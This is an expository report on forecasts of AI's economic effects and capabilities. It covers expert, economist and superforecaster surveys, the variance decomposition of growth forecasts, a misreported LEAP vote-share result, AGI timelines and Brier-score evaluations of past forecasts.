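No group's median growth forecast comes near double digits, even for AI that outperforms people at most tasks. Anthropic's three scenarios imply average growth of roughly 2.3%, 3.6% and 7.8% a year over the same five years, assuming growth was about 2% a year beforehand. The median economist expects superhuman AI to bring slightly less growth by the end of 2029 than Anthropic's middle scenario, in which people do 88% of work without AI.

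But the growth forecasts for 2025–29 are weaker evidence about AI's economic power than they seem. The rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, a year after the forecast period ends, and 2025 was nearly over when the survey began. An economist could believe that this AI would cause explosive growth within two years of its arrival and still reasonably forecast 3.3% for 2025–29.

The forecasts for 2045–49 don't have this problem. By then AI would have been better than people at most tasks for around 15 years, and firms would have had time to build the factories and robots. The median economist still expected 3.5% growth, with only a 10% chance of more than 7%. Weak links might well hold growth down for that long, but 90% confidence seems too high. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too much on historical data, which the survey pages displayed prominently next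 to the questions.

Economists expected larger changes in labor force participation. The rate was 62.6% in January 2025, and they expected it to be 61% in 2030, or about 59% if AI progress is rapid. By 2050, they expected 55% in the rapid scenario, with an interval from 45.5% to 61%. They expected 59.2% by then even in the slow scenario, mostly because the population is aging. The 4.2-point difference between the scenarios, about 10 million people, is therefore the part attributable to AI.

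Economists expected unemployment of 5% in 2030, or 6% if AI progress is rapid. In 2025, Amodei suggested that AI could raise it to 10–20% within five years. The economists also expected the richest tenth of households to own 75% of the country's wealth by 2030 in the rapid scenario, up from 71% in 2023.

The groups made similar forecasts but differed on policy. Retraining for displaced workers was popular with every group, but 57% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists.

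### Whether people disagree about AI or about its effects

Cunningham concluded from his collection of published forecasts that the dispute was about how capable AI would become and not about economics. Karger and colleagues tested this on their own respondents by splitting up the variance of the growth forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread. The starting point is a standard identity:

Var(g) = E[Var(g | S)] + Var(E[g | S])

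Here g is average growth and S is the scenario that comes true. The first term is the variation in growth that remains once the scenario is known, and the second is the variation from not knowing the scenario. The researchers then split each term into the uncertainty that individual forecasters expressed and the disagreement among them. The four parts for economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–29 are as follows.

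| Share of total variance | Forecasters' own uncertainty | Disagreement between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Growth within a given scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which scenario comes true | 4.9% | 0.3% |

About five-sixths of the variance comes from the uncertainty economists express in their own forecasts. They also disagree with one another, almost entirely about how much growth a given level of AI would bring.

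A quarter of economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 20% or more, and another quarter gave it less than 7%. The typical economist expects the rapid scenario to add only about one percentage point to growth, so that disagreement moves the overall forecast by about 0.13 percentage points. Forecasts of growth within the rapid scenario differ much more, with the middle half ranging from 2.9% to 4.5%.

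The method somewhat understates disagreement about AI. The researchers asked for intervals only for the rapid scenario and for growth overall, so they had to treat the slow and moderate scenarios as one. Two economists who disagree about which of those will happen therefore count as agreeing about AI. A rough calculation from the published quartiles suggests that fixing this would move about two points of the total variance from the top row to the bottom row, which wouldn't change the conclusion. Respondents may also have imagined different AI systems under the same label, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge.

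A more serious limit is that the rapid scenario may fall short of what the boldest AI leaders expect. Cunningham's collection includes forecasts that start from the assumption that AI can do every human task, and the people who made them could disagree with economists mainly about how capable AI will become. But even if the economists in this survey were sure the rapid scenario was coming, their typical growth forecast for this decade would rise by less than a percentage point, so news of better models is unlikely to change their minds about the economy.

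Disagreement within each group is larger than disagreement between the groups, so profession also explains less than the phrase "economists against technologists" implies. Fortune (2026) describes a sharp public disagreement between Daron Acemoglu and Erik Brynjolfsson, two leading economists and former colleagues, over how much AI will raise productivity. Acemoglu points out that there isn't much evidence of wide adoption outside coding.

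### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to track how people respond to events, which a one-time survey can't do. LEAP questions the same people every month for three years. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from AI companies (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

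For 2030, the median expert on the panel expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours and AI to use 7% of the country's electricity. The economists who answered Karger and colleagues expected 10% and 4%. Both surveys came from the same institute within a few months of each other, so the choice of respondents alone may account for a large part of the difference. (An hour counts as assisted even if AI does only a little of the work in it, so neither figure is comparable with the estimate that AI was involved in 1.4% of work in mid-2026.)

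The panel's experts disagree widely about particular breakthroughs. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved 14 years before that deadline.

The panel's median expert also expected 15% of adults to use AI for companionship every day by 2030. In the spring of 2026, 68% of experts and 67% of the public said AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. Over the same period, 58% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the US to be positive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people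 or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. An event of that size would be terrible but wouldn't transform society, so the figure shouldn't count as support for predictions of upheaval by 2030.

Panelists rate AI's overall impact on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised. A technology of the decade, such as credit cards, is at level 7. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be at level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. The last two figures add up to about a one-in-three chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, although the experts' figures for 2030 are modest.

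### A share of votes reported as a probability

The panel's most quoted result was misreported. When the panel launched in November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. The institute had asked panelists what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI, rather than how likely each scenario was.

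A predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Suppose that a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance. If it happens, 90% of the panel will recognize it, and if it doesn't, 10% will choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share of votes is then

0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%

But the most likely share is 10%. Someone with these beliefs could reasonably answer 30% or 10%, depending on how the institute scores the answers, and someone who misread the question would answer 25%. Under the same assumptions, an answer of 23% corresponds to a 16% chance of rapid progress. Different assumptions would give a different probability, and nobody knows which ones the panelists made or how many read the question correctly.

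Readers pointed this out within weeks, and the institute corrected its report and announcement in early December 2025. In the corrected text of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the average expert predicts that "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The institute kept the question, arguing that it must be possible to score the answers. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but the institute can count the panelists' votes. That is a good reason to ask the question, though also asking directly for a probability would have avoided the confusion.

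The error affects only one of the 18 questions, so it is no reason to dismiss the panel. It also doesn't fully apply to the 14% that economists gave in the other survey. Karger and colleagues asked for probabilities that added up to 100%, but each was still the probability that a panel of experts would choose that scenario.

In both surveys respondents also had to choose the *best match* of three scenarios, so someone who expects AI to stall had to choose "slow" and someone who expects a superintelligence had to choose "rapid". The chance of everything in the rapid description coming true must therefore be lower than the 14%. Some critics thought that even the slow scenario assumed far too much progress, while a few panelists thought AI had already reached it.

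### Framing, selection and averages

Small changes in wording can change forecasts greatly. In a 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the odds of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of events such as a lightning strike as examples. People with no settled view of a very unlikely event apparently base their answers on the scale they are given.

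Experts' answers also depend on how a question is worded. Karger and colleagues cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median date for AI outperforming people at all tasks was 2047. Grace and colleagues asked other researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the median was 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Quoting only one date can make AI researchers seem to expect either fast or slow progress.

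Selection bias is harder to correct. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 147 of them, or 3%, finished the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and had published less in the top journals. Only two came from the group of well-known economists. Weighting the answers to match the invited group's experience and location changed the results little, but it can't correct for interest in the subject. People who think AI is a fad may not want to spend a working day on the survey, and $100 an hour won't attract many senior people at leading AI companies. It isn't clear which way this biases the results, and 27 respondents are too few to represent the AI industry.

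The choice between mean and median matters most for extreme outcomes. Suppose an economist sees a 90% chance of 2.5% growth and a 10% chance of 15%. The median forecast is 2.5%, the same as if 15% growth were impossible, but the mean is 3.75%. If everyone in a survey forecast 5% and a third of them then switched to 30%, the survey's median would still be 5%. Economists' mean probability for the rapid scenario was 14%, but their median was 10%, because a minority gave much higher figures.

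The same thing happens with intervals. The median AI expert gave a 10% chance that growth in the rapid scenario would exceed 6.5% a year by 2030. When Karger and colleagues pooled all the AI experts' distributions, the 90th percentile was growth of 10% a year, the highest value they allowed. A median summarizes the typical respondent's best guess well, but it is a poor guide to how seriously the group takes the possibility of explosive growth.

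### Dates for AGI

The panel answered questions about AGI from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the answers in June. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. That is a higher bar than matching most people. A footnote in the same post gives an even stricter definition, which requires a system to beat the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

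The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median forecast of 2047.

People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. Multiplying by the 80% chance that the condition is met gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, and 50% only in the late 2050s. The institute published no figure for 2030, but the implied chance would have to be well below 20%. Hassabis gives AGI about a 50% chance by 2030, and the AI Futures Project gives 35 to 65% before 2028, using a definition at least as demanding. Differences in definition are far too small to explain this gap.

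The panel's dates may be too late. In the same survey, the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 a model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. Superforecasters expected this in 2028 and the public in 2037. By September 2026, models could already complete tasks of about three hours at that success rate, so reaching eight hours takes 1.4 more doublings of task length. That would happen in early 2027 at the recent pace and by the summer of 2027 at the slower pace from before 2024. An expert who expected this only in 2030 would have to think the trend was about to slow to a fraction of any rate METR has measured. It seems more likely that many panelists weren't following the trend closely. The survey also closed before the autumn's results in mathematics and METR's assessment of Anthropic.

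Forecasters on Metaculus have tended to give earlier dates, but for a different sort of system. Their main AGI question requires a single AI to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, do well on exam questions in many subjects, write working code, and assemble a model car from its instructions. According to 80,000 Hours, at the end of 2024 they gave such a system a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. Because of the model car task, the date depends partly on progress in robotics. In late 2025 the platform's median date for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032. These forecasts predate this year's advances, so they are more useful for showing how the definition affects the date than as current estimates.

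### Why technologists and economists stay apart

In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute study, hearing each other's arguments did not bring 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts closer together on economic growth. According to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the median superforecaster initially gave a 5% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the median AI expert gave 25%. Participants read one another's reasoning and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the AI experts' median was still 25%, and the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5%.

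The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller, more intensive exercise, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI's danger to humanity. They spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarize the other side's arguments to its satisfaction. Their forecasts didn't converge either.

The Asterisk article, written by a skeptic of explosive growth who has debated it for years, argues that the arguments on both sides are weak. In Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, growth passes 20% a year and keeps rising under some assumptions, but continues as usual under others. A reader who already finds one set of assumptions plausible keeps the same view. On this account, people's forecasts come mostly from expectations they have formed over a lifetime of other evidence.

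Bayes' rule shows why shared evidence needn't close such a gap. The rule multiplies a person's odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The skeptic's 5% is odds of 1:19, and the technologist's 25% is odds of 1:3. If both accept a piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of three, their odds become 3:19 and 1:1, or 14% and 50%. Both have updated correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from 20 to 36 percentage points. Moving the skeptic from 5% to 25% would take a likelihood ratio of more than six, and no theoretical model of growth is evidence that strong.

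This is a better explanation than bias or stubbornness, though it doesn't settle whose starting point is better. Neither group's record is a clear reason to trust it over the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions, but superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress the most, according to Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

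Events seem to have changed forecasts more than debate did. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the same people's answers from the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. The LEAP experts' average forecast of AI's level on the Technological Richter Scale in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved in nine months because the superforecasters, who were more skeptical, moved further.

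Forecasts about the economy have not changed in the same way. Karger and colleagues compared their results with LEAP answers from February 2026 and found that the panelists gave rapid progress a higher probability but made much the same economic forecasts. New models have given panelists plenty of evidence about what AI can do, but changing their minds about growth would take several years of unusual productivity figures, which nobody has yet.

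## Scoring past forecasts of AI progress

Argument has barely changed the views of technologists or economists, so past accuracy might be a better guide to whom to believe. People have made numerical forecasts of AI progress since at least 2016, and enough of their deadlines have passed to score the forecasts.

### What a wrong forecast costs

The most common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

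B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, and picking probabilities at random gives about 0.33.

| Stated probability | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
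| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the penalty for a 95% forecast is 361 times as large if the event doesn't happen as if it does. Raising a forecast from 80% to 95% lowers the score by 0.0375 if the event happens and raises it by 0.2625 if it doesn't, so the higher forecast improves the average score only if such events happen more than seven times out of eight.

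If events of some kind happen with frequency q and a forecaster always gives them a probability of p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second is the penalty for misjudging the odds. A forecaster who says 95% about events that happen 70% of the time will average 0.21 + 0.06, or 0.27. That is worse than the 0.25 that someone who knows nothing would get by always saying 50%, even though the forecaster is right far more often than not.

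To check calibration, a scorer groups forecasts by their stated probability and counts how many in each group came true. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra listed five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder tasks she gave a 20% chance. She checked both lists on August 13 in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Number expected by December | Number met by August |
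|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 0 or 1 |

AI could play a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old, probably make a simple visual novel, and solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It couldn't yet clearly organize a child's birthday party or make a coherent four-minute film. In the bottom row, the doubtful case is writing a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science journal. AI agents had proved enough new results that Cotra thought they had done this in spirit, but several people told her the agents couldn't explain the work well enough to write the paper.

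Cotra's Brier score in August was 0.22 if the paper counts and 0.16 if it doesn't. If AI manages the party and the film by December, the score improves to 0.10 or 0.04, respectively. The same ten forecasts could therefore look mediocre or very good, depending on whether AI completes those two tasks and whether the paper counts. Even 20 forecasts made with 95% confidence would be a weak test, because someone who is right only 80% of the time has a 7% chance of getting at least 19 right.

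### AI researchers in 2016 and 2022

In 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel. For each task, the researchers estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a leading lab could do it within a year of trying. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) compares the median answers with what AI could do about five and a half years into the forecast period.

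The researchers' answers implied that about nine of the 32 milestones would have happened by then. Levermore judged that ten had, but gave a 90% interval of seven to 15 because many cases were debatable. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.19. It would have been 0.26 or 0.27 if the researchers had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, or to come 1.5 times as soon.

Predicting how many milestones will be reached is easier than predicting which will come first. Someone who knew only that about nine of the 32 milestones would be reached, and gave each of the 32 a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. The researchers' knowledge of particular tasks improved on that score by only 0.03, though Levermore thinks his rounding made their score slightly worse.

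The wording of a question also affected the score. When Grace asked for the year by which AI would have an even chance of writing a top-40 hit, the median answer was ten years away. When she asked in the same survey for the chance of a hit within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%. If AI has written no hit by the deadline, the first answer gets a Brier score of 0.25 and the second gets a better score of 0.08.

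Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and the new forecasts were much less accurate. According to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, AI had met nine of the milestones by the time he wrote in 2023, all before the new median dates. The researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening that early. AI had met some before the survey, including a poker milestone met in 2019 that the researchers expected in 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and met five more, which they had expected to take four to ten years.

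Alexander suspects that people without a detailed view pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as six for something hard but not impossible. In 2016 this happened to give good dates. In the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, half as far as it would have if researchers had given the same number of years both times.

Forecasters can also score well early on and still be badly wrong. In 2016, the researchers' median date for AI proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals was 2066, and in 2022 it was 2037. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in 2026, 40 years before the first date and 11 before the second. But AI had proved no such theorem when Levermore scored the forecasts, so the 2066 forecast improved the researchers' score.

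### Benchmarks compared with everything else

Metaculus ran a tournament, with prize money, that asked forecasters about more than AI capabilities. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, commissioned the 111 questions in 2019, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyzes the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023.

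Most of the questions had numerical answers, so Prieto looked at where the true value fell in each forecast's probability distribution. True values should be spread evenly across the percentiles if forecasters are unbiased. If most fall in the upper half, the forecasters underestimated progress.

Prieto found no overall bias, but only because errors in opposite directions canceled out. Forecasters underestimated scores on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though chance could easily explain that error.

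These results are the main quantitative support for the idea that forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate its effects, but they only weakly support the claim about economic effects. The economic questions included the stock-market value of technology companies, which can fall when interest rates rise even if AI is doing well. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends partly on conference deadlines.

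The forecasts weren't very accurate either. Metaculus uses a log score, which is higher when a forecaster puts more probability near the true value and zero when the probability is spread evenly over the whole range. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site, and about 30% of the forecasts scored below zero. When forecasters were too optimistic, the true value fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th and 50th. With good calibration, it would fall between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

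The 2022 study in which superforecasters and experts failed to persuade one another was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants made forecasts on 172 questions, 38 of which had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

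| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level Mathematical Olympiad result by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Scoring these as four yes-or-no forecasts gives Brier scores of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for Olympiad gold worsened their score more than a 95% forecast of an event that didn't happen would have. These scores make both groups look less accurate than they were, because they cover only questions on which AI did surprisingly well. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

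Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The experts' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air that year was 600,000 tons, and the superforecasters' was 320,000. Machines removed 10,000 tons. These forecasts weren't about AI, but the errors fit the view that physical technologies spread more slowly than people expect.

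Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change and assuming the current trend would continue. The median forecast was much more accurate but still didn't beat the trend rule. This somewhat supports extending METR's measurements by a few years rather than trusting any one expert's intuition, although many of the 38 questions were about slow-moving quantities, which suit the trend rule.

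### One year ahead

The forecasts closest to today's AI come from a survey by the website AI Digest. Around the end of 2024, it asked 421 people, mostly early in their careers and already interested in AI risk, what would happen by the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts for 2025 with the results.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
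|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

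The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. On Cybench, respondents' forecasts were 20 points too low, partly because many thought companies would be reluctant to report strong hacking abilities.

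Respondents also gave the chances that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' risks. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The penalties are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, for a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as always answering 50%. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody can score that forecast.)

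Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it. The average was 81%, very close to the 80% expected. For revenue, only 58% did. Part of the miss came from the survey itself, which gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But many of them assumed that revenue would at most triple, which would have produced only $19.2 billion even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion.

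In August 2025, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By his account, models had saturated the benchmark (solved nearly all of its problems) by September 2026, about four years earlier than he expected. If he was referring to the same problems as the AI Digest survey, models had passed his 2026 figure before 2026 began. He gave single figures with no range, so the size of his error can't show whether he was overconfident.

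Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel made a similar error about programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% shortly after the survey closed in December 2025, though this meant solving only five problems, since the set had 15.

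The panel may do better on time horizons. In the spring of 2026, its experts expected models to reach 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed, which made both forecasts seem too low. But the figure was still about three hours in September, so the forecasts could turn out nearly right.

A forecast's score can depend on the question's resolution rules. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that Dan Mayland gave a 2% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027. The question counts a solution only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, recognizes it, and the institute's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. The institute can't recognize the 2026 proof of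 the Riemann hypothesis in time, so Mayland will score almost perfectly even though AI has already helped solve a prize problem in the ordinary sense.

The panel's experts and superforecasters gave about a 20% chance for 2030, perhaps with the same rule in mind. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) is stricter in another way, since it requires an AI "operating independently". Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the proof, so the proof might not count even if it is published.

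### Whether forecasters overestimate economic effects

The scored forecasts give mixed support to the claim that people underestimate AI's capabilities, and almost none to the claim that they overestimate its economic effects.

| Forecasts | AI capability | Economic and social effects |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2016 | About right at first | None scored |
| Metaculus tournament | Too low | Economic indicators slightly high, perhaps by chance |
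| Researchers, 2022 | Much too low | None scored |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Much too low | Some economic answers due in 2030 |
| AI Digest survey, for 2025 | About right or somewhat low | Revenue too low, public concern too high |

Forecasters underestimated AI capabilities most around 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Other forecasts have overestimated progress. Early in 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on the quantitative measures in *AI 2027* had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Part of the shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, where the scenario had models scoring 85% by mid-2025 and the best reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than in the scenario, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

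Revenue forecasts have the clearest scores of any economic forecasts, and they have tended to be too low. According to Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also underestimated revenue for 2025, expecting about $17 billion for the three companies, but overestimated most of the benchmarks, which is the reverse of the supposed pattern. She forecast $110 billion for December 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic had almost reached that by August.

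AI companies' revenue is a poor measure of AI's effect on the economy. Their 2025 revenue of $30.4 billion equals about 0.1% of US GDP, so it could double without any visible change in productivity. None of these sets includes a scored forecast of GDP growth, productivity, wages or unemployment. Furman's recollection of experts who were right about the models but wrong about jobs fits the pattern, but it is a single account, and nobody recorded the experts' probabilities.

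Even the evidence on capabilities is weaker than it looks from the number of questions. If forecasters were equally likely to aim too high or too low, four independent questions would all miss in the same direction one time in eight. That chance falls below 5% only with six or more questions. Benchmark questions aren't independent, because a better model tends to score higher on all of them. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are strongly related, perhaps because they reflect one underlying level of capability.

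When the errors on n questions have an average correlation of ρ, the questions are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nobody has published ρ for these sets, but at 0.5, five benchmarks are worth 1.7 questions. At 0.2, the 38 questions in the 2022 tournament would be worth about 4.5.

The experts gave the four AI results in that tournament probabilities between 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, multiplying these ratios would favor the experts' picture of AI progress by 65 to one. If all four results came from a single surprise about language models, the factor would be between two and four. That is a reason to give the experts more weight on AI capability, but not to ignore the superforecasters.

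### Forecasting after a surprise

In 2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted AI benchmark scores for June 2022. According to Planned Obsolescence, they expected 57% on MMLU and 13% on MATH, but the actual scores were 68% and 50%. They had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20% on MATH.

Steinhardt's own expectations for MATH had been even lower. His new forecasts for July 2023 were much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his predicted distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, which is consistent with good calibration.

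Other forecasters didn't learn as quickly. The 2022 tournament began the same month that the MATH score reached 50%, yet its superforecasters still underestimated progress on the same benchmarks. They and the experts also expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost $100–180 million, a small fraction of what OpenAI and Anthropic already spend on training each year. The median forecasts in the AI Digest survey were much more accurate, but its respondents were volunteers who followed AI closely, so the improvement may come from asking different people.

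Forecasters can also overcorrect after a surprise. After o3, the survey respondents' forecasts for FrontierMath went from too low to slightly too high. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a middle 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. After Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at about 12 hours in February, she called this forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours. METR's November result was 27 hours. It comes from different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but for now her January forecast looks more accurate than her later guess.

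People who follow a measure closely and have a trend to extend therefore seem to make smaller errors over time. Nobody has yet had the chance to improve this way at forecasting AI's effect on employment or growth, because those forecasts have never been scored.

### From short deadlines to 2030

Most of the scored forecasts looked one to three years ahead, and the end of 2030 is four years away. Prieto found that the Metaculus forecasts were no less accurate at around two years than at under one, so the longer horizon may be a smaller problem than disagreement among forecasters, who can agree about next year's benchmarks and still disagree completely about 2030.

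Respondents to the AI Digest survey were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for machines better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that, taken naively, this puts AI on track for 2030. But respondents who expected such machines after 2030 did as well on the benchmarks as those who expected them sooner, and slightly better by average score. The 2025 benchmarks therefore gave no reason to prefer the earlier date. A person can expect high scores and still think they will translate slowly into useful work.

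Similarly, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to use short-range skill to decide whose long-range judgments to trust, but so far it hasn't been able to.

The record of short-range forecasts is more useful for deciding how wide a forecast's range should be. Well-informed people's 80% intervals for benchmarks contained the actual result about 80% of the time, so their ranges for the next year or two deserve some trust. Their 80% intervals for revenue contained it 58% of the time. If errors follow a bell curve, the revenue intervals would have to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach 80%. That correction is based on one question in one unusual year, and applying it to GDP in 2030 would assume that growth is as hard to predict as the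 revenue of three young companies.

The 2022 tournament includes broader economic questions, on labor force participation in rich countries and on the share of US GDP from software and information services. Their answers are due in 2030.

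## Judging the record of named forecasters and bold claims

Most people encounter predictions about AI as quotations from one well-known person. Few such people make enough forecasts with stated probabilities for anyone to calculate a Brier score. Their records can still be checked, but admirers and critics tend to remember only the quotations that suit them.

### Recovering the forecast

A fair check of a forecast starts with what the person said, when they said it and when it was supposed to happen. The table gives these details for eight claims, five predicting fast change and three expressing doubt.

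| Forecaster | Year | Claim | Deadline | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | "Will" |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2016 | AI does better than radiologists | 2021, perhaps 2026 | "Completely obvious" |
| Elon Musk | 2019 | Tesla has robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | "Very confident" |
| Elon Musk | 2024 | AI is smarter than the smartest human | April 2026 | "Probably" |
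| Dario Amodei | 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | "I think" |
| Yann LeCun | 2022 | Text models can't learn a simple fact of physics | None | "Never" |
| Gary Marcus | 2022 | AI can't do three of five listed tasks | 2029 | Offered a $100,000 bet |
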